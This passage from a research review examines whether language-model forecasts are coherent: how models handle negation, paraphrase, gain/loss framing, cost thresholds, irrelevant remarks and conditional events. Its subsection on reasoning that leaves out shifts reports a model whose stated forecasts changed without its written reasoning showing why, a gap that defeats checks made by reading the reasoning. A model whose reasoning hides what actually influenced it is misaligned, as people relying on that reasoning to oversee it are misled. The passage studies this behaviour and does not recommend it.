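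More recent models still have trouble with some negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked open-ended questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", for which any city except Madrid would be correct. They counted only cases where the model had correctly answered the question without the negation. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer to 52% of the negated questions and Claude Sonnet 5 to 40%. The open models repeated an original answer more often when they were more confident in it.

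Yoon and colleagues traced the errors inside several open models and found that a "not" weakens the retrieval of the original answer and strengthens a few default alternatives, such as Paris for capitals. In one component of Gemma 3 12B, the share of attention going to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model handled the negation correctly, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated its original answer. The negation still had an effect when the model repeated its answer, but it was too weak to change that answer.

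These questions are odd, and a model could reasonably treat "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a typing error. Their answers are also names rather than probabilities. But the wrong answers suggest a pattern to look for in forecasts. A model that overlooked "not" would give an event and its complement the same probability. The two probabilities should sum to 1, but they would sum to 0.2 if both were 0.1 and to 1.8 if both were 0.9. The sums would therefore be too low for unlikely events and too high for likely ones.

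### Leaning towards "yes" or "no"

A model can also fail negation checks because it favours one answer regardless of the question. If it leans towards "yes", it will give too much probability to both an event and its complement, so the two will sum to more than 1, whereas if it leans towards "no" they will sum to less than 1. The negation gap is unsigned and can't distinguish these cases, so testers also need the average signed difference between the sum and 1.

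Hasan and colleagues tested 29 models for such leans with a benchmark they published in July 2026. Each of its 14,320 prompts contains a short premise and a yes/no question. One premise is "Savir must be at the party", and the model has to say whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. The correct answer is "yes". In the negated version, the model has to say whether this is false, and the correct answer is "no". The models had to answer immediately, with reasoning switched off or set to a minimum where the settings allowed it.

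Some of the negated questions have doubtful answer keys. The premise "Savir might be at the party" leaves open whether he will probably be there, so a careful reader could answer "no" to both the plain question and the negated one, "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The benchmark counts only "yes" as correct for the negated question. Gemma 4 31B, which had the highest accuracy, answered 98% of the plain questions of this kind correctly but only 37% of the negated ones.

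The remaining questions have clearer answers. These are the shares that six of the models got right:

| Model | Plain question, answer "yes" | Plain question, answer "no" | Negated question, answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 71.0% |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 40.6% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
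| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 16.0% |

Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to almost everything. It would fail nearly any negation check, but its answers to the plain questions show that this bias is the cause, rather than the word "not". Granite tended to answer "no". Gemma had no visible bias on plain questions, so its lower score on negated ones seems to reflect difficulty with negation.

However, most of Gemma's drop comes from one wording. A fifth of the negated questions began "Does it not follow that", and the 29 models together got only 29% of these right. Hasan and colleagues also compared "Is it incorrect that" with "Is it not correct that", and "invalid" with "not valid", on otherwise identical questions. Average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% with "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%.

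Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so Sonnet's 17.5% suggests that it was answering a different question. In English, "Is it not correct that he is coming?" often invites the listener to agree that he is. Read that way, the correct answers are reversed and Sonnet scores 82.5%, slightly better than it did with "incorrect" and "invalid". Forecasting questions can be ambiguous in the same way. "Will Russia not land on the Moon by 2030?" could seem to hint that it will. Putting the negation inside a statement is safer, so Li and colleagues used the form "Is it true that the label is not X?"

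### Five explanations for one gap

In September 2026, Li and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of these causes. They put the same questions about 160 texts, each with three possible labels, to Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B, a model released that August. The texts were the 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions, each with several passages. For the medical questions, the system had to judge whether the passages supported "yes", supported "no" or left the matter open. Each text had one negation pair per label, for a total of 480 pairs.

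The average negation gap was 0.064 for Jev. For Qwen, it was 0.293 with the first-token readout and 0.122 with written numbers. These were classification questions, not forecasts, and Qwen ran with reasoning switched off. Li and colleagues accept that larger or reasoning models may do better, as GPT-5's nearly perfect sums suggest.

Li and colleagues asked about each complement both as "not X" and as "either Y or Z". Together with the plain questions about X, these help to separate possible causes:

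| Cause | Pattern it would produce |
|---|---|
| A lean towards "yes" | Probabilities too high on all three kinds of question |
| A lean towards "no" | Probabilities too low on all three |
| Trouble with the word "not" | Errors on "not X" but not on "either Y or Z" |
| Trouble with complements in any wording | Errors on both "not X" and "either Y or Z" but not on "X" |
| Double negatives | Errors mainly on labels that already mean "no", as in "not contradiction" |

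Coherent answers must average 1/3 for "X" and 2/3 for each wording of the complement. The next table shows how far the averages were from these values. Adding the errors for "X" and "not X" gives the difference between the average negation pair's sum and 1.

| System | "X" | "Not X" | "Either Y or Z" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.047 | +0.007 | −0.043 |
| Qwen, first token | −0.095 | −0.169 | −0.232 |
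| Qwen, written numbers | +0.009 | +0.046 | not asked |

Qwen's first-token probabilities were too low on all three kinds of question, which is consistent with a lean towards "no". The shortfall was largest for complements, and Li and colleagues conclude that it mainly concerns them. But a complement should get twice the probability of a single label, so the same proportional shortfall would be twice as large in absolute terms. As a share of the correct value, the shortfall was about 29% for "X", 25% for "not X" and 35% for "either Y or Z". A general lean towards "no" could therefore explain most of the shortfall, and the word "not" does not seem to have made it worse.

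The larger shortfall on "either Y or Z" may come partly from the readout. On 30% of those questions, the model gave "yes" and "no" a combined probability below 0.8, so it had more than a 20% chance of beginning its answer with something else. Without these questions, the average gap between 1 and the summed probabilities for "X" and "either Y or Z" fell from 0.343 to 0.278.

Simply overlooking "not" doesn't explain Qwen's answers either. Its first-token answers to both questions were "no" for 196 pairs and "yes" for only 4. A statement naming one label is true a third of the time, so a model that overlooked "not" would answer "yes" to both questions about half as often as "no" to both.

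Double negatives don't explain the gap either. The labels that could produce them, "contradiction" and "negative", had Qwen's smallest average gaps, 0.105 and 0.114. Without these two labels, its overall gap would be 0.385 instead of 0.293. The largest gap, 0.477, was for "entailment", which means that the second sentence follows from the first. Qwen gave that label an average probability of 0.11 and its negation 0.42. A uniform lean towards "no" would not produce such large differences between labels, so something about the labels must matter too.

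With written numbers, Qwen leaned the other way. The averages suggest that the negated questions caused this, but the results differed between the two kinds of text. On the sentence pairs, Qwen's written probabilities were 0.030 too low for "X" and 0.056 too high for "not X". On the medical questions they were too high for both, by 0.072 for "X" and 0.029 for "not X", which looks more like a general lean towards "yes". Li and colleagues didn't collect written answers to "either Y or Z", so their data can't separate trouble with "not" from trouble with complements here.

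Jev answered "yes" to both questions in 31 pairs and "no" to both in one. Most of this lean towards "yes" comes from the plain statements. Its answers for "not X" were almost exactly right on average, but they were 0.029 too high on the sentence pairs and 0.029 too low on the medical questions. Jev gave "either Y or Z" too little probability, so it didn't lean towards "yes" everywhere.

Jev's gap also varied more with its confidence than Qwen's did. It averaged 0.142 when Jev's answer to the plain question was between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that answer was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Qwen's first-token gap fell only from 0.296 for middling answers to 0.272 for extreme ones. Qwen often gave "the label is X" a probability near 0 and then gave "the label is not X" one well below 1. To check that confidence alone didn't explain Jev's advantage, Li and colleagues looked only at pairs where the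 two systems gave "X" similar probabilities. Jev's gap there was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257.

### Negation or any rewording

Testers can use a *paraphrase control* to distinguish trouble with negation from sensitivity to any rewording. The control keeps the question's meaning but changes its wording about as much as the negation does.

Suppose a model gives 0.60 to an event and 0.48 to its complement. The two should sum to 1, so the gap is 0.08. If the model gives 0.68 to a paraphrase of the original question, rewording changes its answer by just as much, and the gap is no evidence of a problem specific to negation. If it gives the paraphrase 0.61, rewording explains little of the gap. One pair is too little evidence, so the tester compares the average gap with the average change from paraphrasing over many pairs.

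Li and colleagues point out that they had no paraphrase control. The closest thing in their study is the comparison between "not X" and "either Y or Z". Jev's answers to these differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as its negation gap of 0.064, so sensitivity to wording could account for much of its incoherence. Qwen's first-token answers differed by 0.106, far less than its gap of 0.293, so sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain most of that gap.

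The earlier forecasting studies also tested paraphrases separately, and those results can serve as a control. Paleka and colleagues' market-maker score treats two paraphrases with answers a and b the same way as a negation pair with answers a and 1 − b, so the failure rates are directly comparable. OpenAI's o1-mini failed paraphrase checks about as often as negation checks, at 56% on website questions and 53% on news questions. Its answers seem to have been unstable in general, and negation made them no worse. GPT-4o failed negation checks more often than paraphrase checks on questions about events up to 2028, at 49% against 37%.

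GPT-3.5 also had more trouble with negation than with paraphrasing. In tests by Fluri and colleagues, it had gaps above 0.2 on 52.6% of negation pairs, while its answers to paraphrases differed by more than 0.2 on only 30.8% of questions. The paraphrase score used the largest difference among several wordings, which gave the model more chances to fail, so the comparison understates its extra trouble with negation. GPT-4's rates were 10.9% for negation and 12.5% for paraphrases, so it showed no sign of a special problem with negation.

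Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, studied simulations of public opinion, in which a model plays a person who updates a probability after hearing what others think. Their design included a paraphrase control. In one case, the prompt states that a box holds a single token, either red or blue. It gives the model's current probability for "the token is red" as 0.25 and states that two of its four peers say 0.8 and two say 0.2. In the complementary version, the claim is "the token is blue", and every probability p becomes 1 − p. The two answers should therefore sum to 1.

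Imel and Qi put 24 such cases to Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are all small open models. The average gap was two to ten times the change that a paraphrase produced. Neither claim contained the word "not", so the models had trouble with complements even in positive wording. Replacing "the token is blue" with "the token is not red" increased the average gap for Qwen and Llama but reduced it for Gemma. The gaps persisted when Imel and Qi averaged 80 answers to each question, so random variation wasn't the main cause.

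They also tested Qwen3-4B on 48 real claims from fact-checking organisations. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation summed to 1.35 on average when the claim was true and 1.02 when it was false. The average for false claims was close to the coherent value of 1 because sums above and below 1 cancelled out. Individual sums for those claims differed from 1 by 0.29 on average.

The control, a paraphrase, changed only the words of the claim, while the complementary version also changed every number in the prompt. Some of the extra error could therefore come from how the models handled a starting probability of 0.75 instead of 0.25, and have little to do with negation.

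## Rewording and framing the same event

A forecast is incoherent if it changes when someone rewords the question, even without negating it. Testers check for this by paraphrasing the question, presenting the same facts as a gain or a loss, or adding an irrelevant remark. Whether a changed answer is an error depends on what information the new wording adds.

| Change to the prompt | A changed answer is an error when | A changed answer can be reasonable when |
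|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Both versions resolve the same way in every outcome and hint at nothing different | The new wording alters the criteria or adds a hint, as "Will the bill finally pass?" suggests earlier delays |
| Gain or loss wording | The model gives the event a different probability on the same facts | The model is giving advice, and the wording is a clue to what the person wants or fears |
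| Irrelevant remark | The remark has no bearing on the event | The remark is weak evidence, as an investor's optimism might be |

Choices can change while the probabilities stay the same, as in the Asian disease problem, so a test that records only a model's advice can't show whether its forecast changed.

### Paraphrases

Paleka and colleagues scored paraphrases in the same way as negations. If a model gives 0.7 to one wording and 0.4 to the other, a trader can move both prices to 0.555 and make 9.5 cents whether or not the event happens. These are the results for three models:

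| Model and questions | Paraphrase pairs failed | Negation pairs failed | Average paraphrase score | Average negation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, forecasting websites | 56% | 58% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| o1-mini, news articles | 53% | 52% | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini, news articles | 27% | 43% | 0.013 | 0.036 |
| GPT-4o, events up to 2028 | 37% | 49% | 0.014 | 0.033 |

Most of o1-mini's negation failures would therefore probably have happened with any rewording. The average scores allow a rough estimate of how much negation itself adds. For small errors, the market-maker score grows with the square of the error, and the squares of independent errors add up on average. Negating a question also rewords it, so subtracting the paraphrase score from the negation score estimates the part due to negation itself. By this estimate, negation accounts for almost none of o1-mini's score on website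 questions and roughly a quarter on news questions. It accounts for 64% of GPT-4o-mini's score and 58% of GPT-4o's.

The estimate assumes that paraphrasing and negating changed the wording by similar amounts. Factors other than the word "not" also contribute to what remains after the subtraction. For example, a model biased towards "yes" can pass a paraphrase check and still fail a negation check.

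Some of the failures could also be random variation, which Paleka and colleagues did not measure. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) reports this variation for newer models, using a forecasting system that ran five times on each of 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation of its forecasts for a question averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4-mini. Two runs on an identical question would therefore differ by nearly five percentage points on average, so a five-point shift between paraphrases is no evidence of a framing effect. If the variation is normally distributed, a shift of ten points or more would occur by chance in about one of every twelve pairs of runs.

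Near the middle of the scale, a pair of forecasts starts to fail Paleka and colleagues' check at a discrepancy of about ten points. For chance alone to produce o1-mini's 56% failure rate, its answers would need a standard deviation of about 12 points, three times that of the GPT-5.4 system. That is a lot of variation, but nobody can rule it out without repeated runs.

The GPT-5.4 system also lists the factors behind each forecast and rates how strongly each counts for or against the event. Separate runs often described the same factor differently, for example as "expiration-day 320 strike magnet" and "pinning at the 320 threshold on expiry". In 86% of the groups of matching factors for GPT-5.4, and 88% for GPT-5.4-mini, the factor counted in the same direction under every description. In the other groups, it counted for the event under some descriptions and against it under others. The descriptions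 came from different runs, so the wording may not have caused the disagreement.

### Gain and loss wording in advice

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (October 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested whether models give different advice when a prompt states the chance of failure instead of the chance of success. They used 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal problems. In one, a person is thinking of investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance of not getting one. Both end by asking what the person should do.

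Each scenario appeared with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The models saw every version in a separate query and had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The table shows how often the recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions:

| Model | Any difference | "Yes" in one version and "no" in the other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.5% |
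| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.1% |

The overall rate was 32.4%, but GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the seven, pulls it up. The average for the other six is about 27%.

Nearly all the changes involved "uncertain". Of the 2,153 changes, 1,301 went from "uncertain" in the gain version to "no" in the loss version, and 681 went from "yes" to "uncertain". In 92% of the changes, then, the loss version made the model more cautious. The models also rated the risk 0.285 points higher on a five-point scale in the loss version. This difference was largest when success was unlikely. It was 0.535 points for a 20% chance of success and 0.109 points for an 80% chance. Three people who didn't know which version each answer was for also found that the answers to the loss versions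 presented the action as riskier.

Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers to the same version disagreed 7.1% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed 34.3% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies. When they told the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the positive or negative phrasing, the rate of changed advice fell from 34.2% to 22.8%. When they stated both probabilities in the prompt, it fell to 6.7%. However, the second remedy made the gain and loss prompts identical, because both now gave the 60% chance of success and then the 40% chance of failure. The remaining 6.7% is therefore just disagreement between repeated answers, and the experiment can't show that models become less sensitive to framing when they see both numbers. A better test would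 compare prompts that list success first with prompts that list failure first. Stating both probabilities is still sensible for anyone who builds an advice tool, because it gives every user the same text.

These results don't show a shift in stated probability, because the prompts supplied the probability and the models didn't have to give one. It is also hard to call either piece of advice wrong. Someone who writes about a 40% chance of failure may be more worried than someone who writes about a 60% chance of success, and an adviser could take that into account. Zhang and colleagues accept that variation may be justified when a person's preferences are unclear. That justification is weaker when the wording comes from a leaflet or a sales pitch, because the wording then doesn't reflect the user's preferences.

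### One threshold in eight settings

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, also from October 2026, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues measured both the probability a model states and the choice it makes. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults and machine failures. They first asked the model for the probability of an event from the evidence alone and averaged five answers. Then, in a new conversation, they presented the same evidence with a decision to make and asked for a probability and a choice.

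Each decision is between acting and holding back. Let p be the probability of the event, c₁ the cost of acting when the event doesn't happen, and c₂ the cost of holding back when it does. Acting costs (1 − p)c₁ on average and holding back costs p·c₂, so acting is better when p is above

p* = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

One case is about a student who may drop out of university. Giving the student support needlessly costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%. Yamin and colleagues put each threshold into eight settings. These four all have a threshold of 1/11:

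| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Insurance | Pay a premium of 100, or risk a loss of 1,100 if the event happens |
| Betting | Stake 100 to win 1,000 if the event happens, or decline |
| Fees | Take 100 for certain, or 1,100 only if the event happens |
| Cost ratio | Act or hold back, when wrongly holding back costs ten times as much as wrongly acting |

A coherent model should give the same probability in every setting and act whenever that probability is above the threshold. The six models in the study, all small open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, did neither reliably.

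When the models answered without written reasoning, adding payoffs shifted their probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24, after correcting for random variation. The correction subtracts the square of the noise floor from the square of the average shift and takes the square root, because independent errors add as squares. For example, an average shift of 0.20 with a noise floor of 0.12 becomes √(0.20² − 0.12²) = 0.16.

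Between a quarter and a half of the choices contradicted the probability in the same response. For example, a model might give the student a 30% chance of dropping out and then withhold support, even though the threshold for giving it was 9%. Written reasoning cut the rate of contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but the others still contradicted themselves 15% to 50% of the time.

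Yamin and colleagues count every shift in probability as an error, but some of their settings contain evidence about how likely the event is. A bookmaker who offers ten to one on an event probably thinks it has less than a 1-in-11 chance of happening, since the bet would otherwise lose money on average. An insurance premium gives a similar clue. A model that lowers its probability after seeing such an offer could be making good use of it. The cost ratio gives no such clue, because the harm done by a mistake isn't evidence of how likely the event is. The published averages combine all eight settings, so they don't show how much of the shift came from bets and premiums.

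The researchers then trained each model on examples that paired its own original probability with the choice that probability implied. The examples did not include real outcomes, so the training reinforced bad forecasts as well as good ones. Training without written reasoning reduced the shift in probabilities to between 0.02 and 0.12. The shift grew by at most 0.02 in settings left out of training, but it doubled or tripled on unfamiliar subjects.

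The choices showed the opposite pattern, contradicting the stated probability about as often on new subjects as on familiar ones, but more often in new settings. When training had left out a whole class of settings, such as both insurance and intervention, between 16% and 43% of the choices were still wrong. Yamin and colleagues had therefore taught the models to keep to the same probability in any setting, but the models still had trouble using it to choose when the payoffs came in an unfamiliar form.

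In another test, they replaced one or both costs in some prompts with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about how many minutes the intervention would take. Without the costs there is no threshold, so the right response is to make no choice. The untrained models correctly identified what was missing, if anything, on only 11% to 43% of prompts when they answered directly. Zhang and colleagues' scenarios also omit how bad a failure would be, so "uncertain" may often have been the best answer to both versions.

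### Irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant remarks to their questions about next-day stock returns. Each of the seven remarks appeared just before the question, as a message from the person requesting the forecast. They tested the remarks only on GPT-OSS-120B, whose average profit per unit stake was 0.002 without them.

| Content of the note | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| The person had coffee that morning | Significant increase |
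| About 10% of the person's savings are in the company | Significant increase |
| The person is scared about what the stock might do next | Significant increase |
| The person loves gambling and big risks | No significant increase reported |
| The person's phone battery is at 70% | Significant increase |
| The person feels "really optimistic about this" | Among the two largest increases |
| The person knows little about forecasting, but has a gut feeling that the probability is around 70% | Among the two largest increases |

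The largest increases were roughly tenfold, which would typically put some of the 14 answers about a stock about two percentage points from a coherent set, instead of 0.2.

A remark can change every forecast without making the set incoherent. Suppose an optimistic note moves the probabilities of the four bins like this:

| Next day's return | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
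| From −1 to 0 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| From 0 to 1 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 1 and above | 0.15 | 0.22 |

If the model's answers for pairs and triples of bins follow from these numbers, the note changes all 14 answers. But each column sums to 1 and describes a possible view of the stock, so a bettor can't make a Dutch book against either one. If the optimism had no basis, the model was wrong to let it change the answers, and a coherence test would miss that mistake. The increases that Andrews and Sarkar measured are therefore a further failure, because they show that the notes moved the answers by amounts that are inconsistent with each other.

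The gut feeling of 70% could do this by pulling every answer towards the same number. Moving each answer in the first column a twentieth of the way to 0.7 gives 0.1775, 0.3675, 0.3675 and 0.1775, which sum to 1.09. A bettor who sells a quarter of a $1 ticket on each bin takes in 27.25 cents and pays out 25. The profit per unit stake is 0.0225, about ten times the model's usual level, although each answer moved by less than three points. A real change of opinion would raise some probabilities and lower others.

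The phone battery note had a smaller effect with the same number, so the presence of "70%" alone probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The note's meaning may matter too, because the model got each question in a new session and "the probability is around 70%" seems to refer to whichever event the question is about. The person therefore appears to have a hunch that the stock has a 70% chance of falling in one session and a 70% chance of not falling in another. If the model gave the hunch a little weight each time, its forecasts would be incoherent partly because the person's estimates were inconsistent. "Optimistic about this" is also vague, since "this" could be the stock or the event in the question. Both of the notes with the largest effects can therefore change meaning between questions. Andrews and Sarkar didn't test a note that gave a 70% chance specifically to a rise in the stock,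 which would remove the ambiguity.

That explanation doesn't work for the coffee or the phone battery, which contain no information about any of the events. Relevant information also increased incoherence. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a headline about the company raised it much more. A headline should change the forecasts, but the new forecasts should still be consistent with each other. Even instructions to count the past returns in each bin and start from those proportions caused a large increase. Incoherence fell when Andrews and Sarkar did the counting themselves and put the results in the prompt.

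### Shifts that the written reasoning leaves out

A user who worries that a stray remark influenced a forecast might look for it in the model's written reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, July 2026) showed that this check can miss real influences. The study used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that its developers trained for forecasting. The model reads news articles, answers an open-ended question and states how likely its answer is to be right.

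The researchers removed one article at a time and averaged three answers to each version of the prompt. In 460 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the full prompt. They measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and character strings, so they could have missed a short but important edit. An average of three answers is also fairly noisy, so some of the shifts in probability may have had nothing to do with the missing article.

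Evidence from the model's internal activations suggests that many of the shifts were real. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads these activations, to predict whether the model's answer would turn out correct. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. Across all experiments, the size of the probe's shifts correlated with the size of the forecast shifts at 0.57. For changes in the reasoning, measured only when articles were removed, the correlation was 0.22.

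The model was much more likely to acknowledge misleading evidence that the researchers added. They inserted a fabricated article for each of 489 questions, and the model followed and cited the article on 81% of them. It followed the article without mentioning it on only 12 questions. The model cannot cite a missing article, which may explain much of the difference. A remark about coffee is in the prompt, like the fabricated article, but a model has less reason to discuss it.

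The reasoning may also come too late to explain the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning, and its confidence was nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. In a model like this, a phrase in the prompt could influence the answer before the model writes any explanation. Sarfati and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they changed the evidence but not the wording of the questions. To find out whether a phrase matters, a tester would do better to run the prompt several times with it and several times without it than to search the reasoning for a mention of it.

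## Conditional questions and events broken into parts

A model can pass every negation and paraphrase check and still give incoherent answers about combined events. Suppose it gives Congress a 40% chance of passing a bill, and the president a 50% chance of signing it if it passes. The chance that both happen must then be 20%. If the model answers 30%, only a check that compares all three answers will find the error.

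### The rules in numbers

In this table, the answers in the middle column fix or limit the one on the right. A, B and C stand for events.

| Check | Answers so far | What the remaining answer must be |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | A: 0.4; B given A: 0.5 | A and B: 0.2 |
| Chained conditional | A: 0.4; B given A: 0.5; C given A and B: 0.5 | All three: 0.1 |
| Expected evidence | B: 0.3; A given B: 0.8; A given not B: 0.2 | A: 0.38 |
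| And | A: 0.7; B: 0.6 | A and B: 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Or | A: 0.7; B: 0.6 | A or B: 0.7 to 1 |
| And with or | A: 0.7; B: 0.6; A and B: 0.4 | A or B: 0.9 |
| But | A: 0.7; B but not A: 0.2 | A or B: 0.9 |
| Nested thresholds | Price above $100: 0.5 | Price above $110: at most 0.5 |
| Partition | Three of four outcomes: 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 | Fourth outcome: 0.1 |

Under the expected evidence rule, which textbooks call the law of total probability, the probability of A is a weighted average of its probability if B happens and its probability if B doesn't. Here that is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. An average can't lie outside the numbers it averages, so an answer for A below 0.2 or above 0.8 would be an error whatever probability the model gave to B.

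When the probabilities of two events add up to more than 1, the events must sometimes happen together, which sets a lower limit on the probability of "and". For example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, so both events must happen at least 30% of the time.

Subtracting the probabilities for two nested thresholds gives the probability of the range between them. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro in separate conversations whether Nvidia's stock would close below certain prices on any day in 2026. It gave 80% for $150 and 90% for $140, which implies a probability of −10% that the year's lowest close is at least $140 but under $150. Gemma-4-31B made the same error, giving 70% for $150 and 80% for $140. Qwen-2.5-32B gave 30% for $140 and 60% for $130, which implies −30% for a lowest close of at least $130 but under $140.

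### Bets that can be called off

A conditional forecast corresponds to a bet that both sides cancel if the condition fails. The buyer of a $1 ticket on "the president signs the bill, if Congress passes it" gets the money back if Congress doesn't pass it. With such tickets, a bettor can make a Dutch book against the model that answers 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3:

| Bettor's gain or loss, in cents | Passed and signed | Passed, not signed | Not passed |
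|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket on "signed, if passed" for 50 cents | +50 | −50 | 0 |
| Buys half a ticket on "passed" for 20 cents | +30 | +30 | −20 |
| Sells a ticket on "passed and signed" for 30 cents | −70 | +30 | +30 |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Paleka and colleagues handle the condition in the same way when they calculate the market-maker score, and the trader makes nothing on a conditional question whose condition fails. Write x for the product of the first two answers and y for the model's answer about both events. The score is then

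−2 ln( √(xy) + √((1 − x)(1 − y)) )

This formula also gives the score for two paraphrases with answers x and y. The model has in effect given "passed and signed" two probabilities, 0.2 and 0.3, so the score is 0.013, slightly above the failure threshold of 0.01. The formula also applies to the chained check, where x is the product of three answers.

The check is much weaker when the condition is unlikely. If a model gives war a 1% chance, its probability of an oil shortage given war hardly affects the product. The model could give 90% for a shortage given war but 0.1% for war and a shortage together, which implies only a 10% chance of a shortage given war. It would still pass, with a score of 0.004.

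### What can go wrong with a condition

A conditional question becomes void if its condition fails, so its forecast can't be compared with an outcome. If the condition has a 40% chance, about six in ten such questions will be void. Nearly all would be void for rare conditions such as a war or a pandemic, where people may want conditional forecasts most. A coherence test can still use these questions, but the conditional check has little power when the condition is rare.

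A reader can also mistake a conditional question for a causal one. Paleka and colleagues themselves describe their example about the space industry and the House of Representatives as evaluating "the influence of one event on another", but a conditional probability is how likely one event is among the cases where the other happens, whether or not one influences the other.

The two readings can give very different numbers. Suppose a central bank makes an emergency rate cut exactly when the economy is in trouble, which has a 30% chance of happening. The cut lowers the chance of a recession from 70% to 50% in a troubled economy, and would lower it from 10% to 5% in a healthy one.

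| | Recession with a cut | Recession without a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional reading: what a cut, or its absence, says about the economy | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Causal reading: what would happen if somebody imposed either policy regardless | 0.185 | 0.28 |

Under the conditional reading, a cut raises the chance of a recession because it shows that the economy is in trouble, while under the causal reading it lowers that chance. The true chance of a cut followed by a recession is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If a model had accurate probabilities but answered the causal question, its answers would imply 0.3 × 0.185, or about 5.6%, and it would fail the conditional check. It would come much closer to passing the expected evidence check, because its answers imply a 25% chance of a recession and the correct figure is 22%. A failure rate doesn't show which reading a model used. Starting the question with "Suppose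 you learn that the bank has cut rates" would make the conditional reading clearer than starting with "If the bank cuts rates".

A tester can mistake a correct forecast for a conjunction fallacy when the two events have different deadlines. For example, a treaty might have a 20% chance of being signed before 2027, and sanctions a 50% chance of ending before 2028. If the combined question asks whether both will happen before 2028, a treaty signed in 2027 also counts. The correct answer could then be 40%, which is higher than the 20% chance of the treaty being signed before 2027.

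Paleka and colleagues' pipeline gives a combined question the later of the two original resolution dates. This is harmless as long as the text keeps a separate deadline for each event, because the forecaster sees only the title and the written criteria. The order of the deadlines also matters. Their absurd example, in full, asks about SpaceX's value in 2030, given Sri Lanka's rice production in 2040. Unless production reached the target early, nobody would know whether the question counted until ten years after the valuation.

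### How often one model broke the rules

By the market-maker score, OpenAI's o1-mini failed these shares of Paleka and colleagues' checks:

| Check | Questions in a set | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 3 | 24% | 23% |
| Or | 3 | 48% | 48% |
| And with or | 4 | 65% | 57% |
| But | 3 | 60% | 63% |
| Conditional | 3 | 41% | 66% |
| Chained conditional | 4 | 30% | 54% |
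| Expected evidence | 4 | 47% | 45% |

The "and" and "or" rules set only limits, so they are easier to pass than the equalities. For any pair of single-event answers, the two rules allow equally wide ranges (0.3 for answers of 0.7 and 0.6), so the width of the range doesn't explain why o1-mini failed "or" twice as often as "and". The model seems to have handled "or" itself less well. GPT-4o also failed "or" more often, but GPT-4o-mini failed "and" more often, so the pattern isn't general.

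The chained check has more answers that could be wrong than the simple conditional check, but o1-mini failed it less often. Multiplying three probabilities usually gives a small number, and the score penalizes the same proportional error less when the numbers are small. If the correct product is 0.2, a model that overstates it by half answers 0.3, which scores 0.013 and fails. If the correct product is 0.05, the same proportional error gives 0.075, which scores only 0.003 and passes.

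The conditional check shows the largest difference between the two sources of questions, with failure rates of 41% and 66%. Each group has hundreds of sets, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The news questions may have included more events with mid-range probabilities, where the check is stricter, but the failure rates alone can't confirm that.

### Events that link two stocks or two days

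Written questions about two events always leave some doubt about the wording. Andrews and Sarkar avoided this by linking numerical events. Each of the 16 joint questions in their two-stock test had the form "stock A's return falls in this bin and stock B's falls in that one". These questions added 0.0024 to the average profit per unit stake, which is more than GPT-OSS-120B's whole average of 0.002 on the basic single-stock test.

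Their control kept every set at eight questions. Four of them ask for the probability that stock A's return falls in each of its four bins. The other four are joint questions, chosen in one of two ways:

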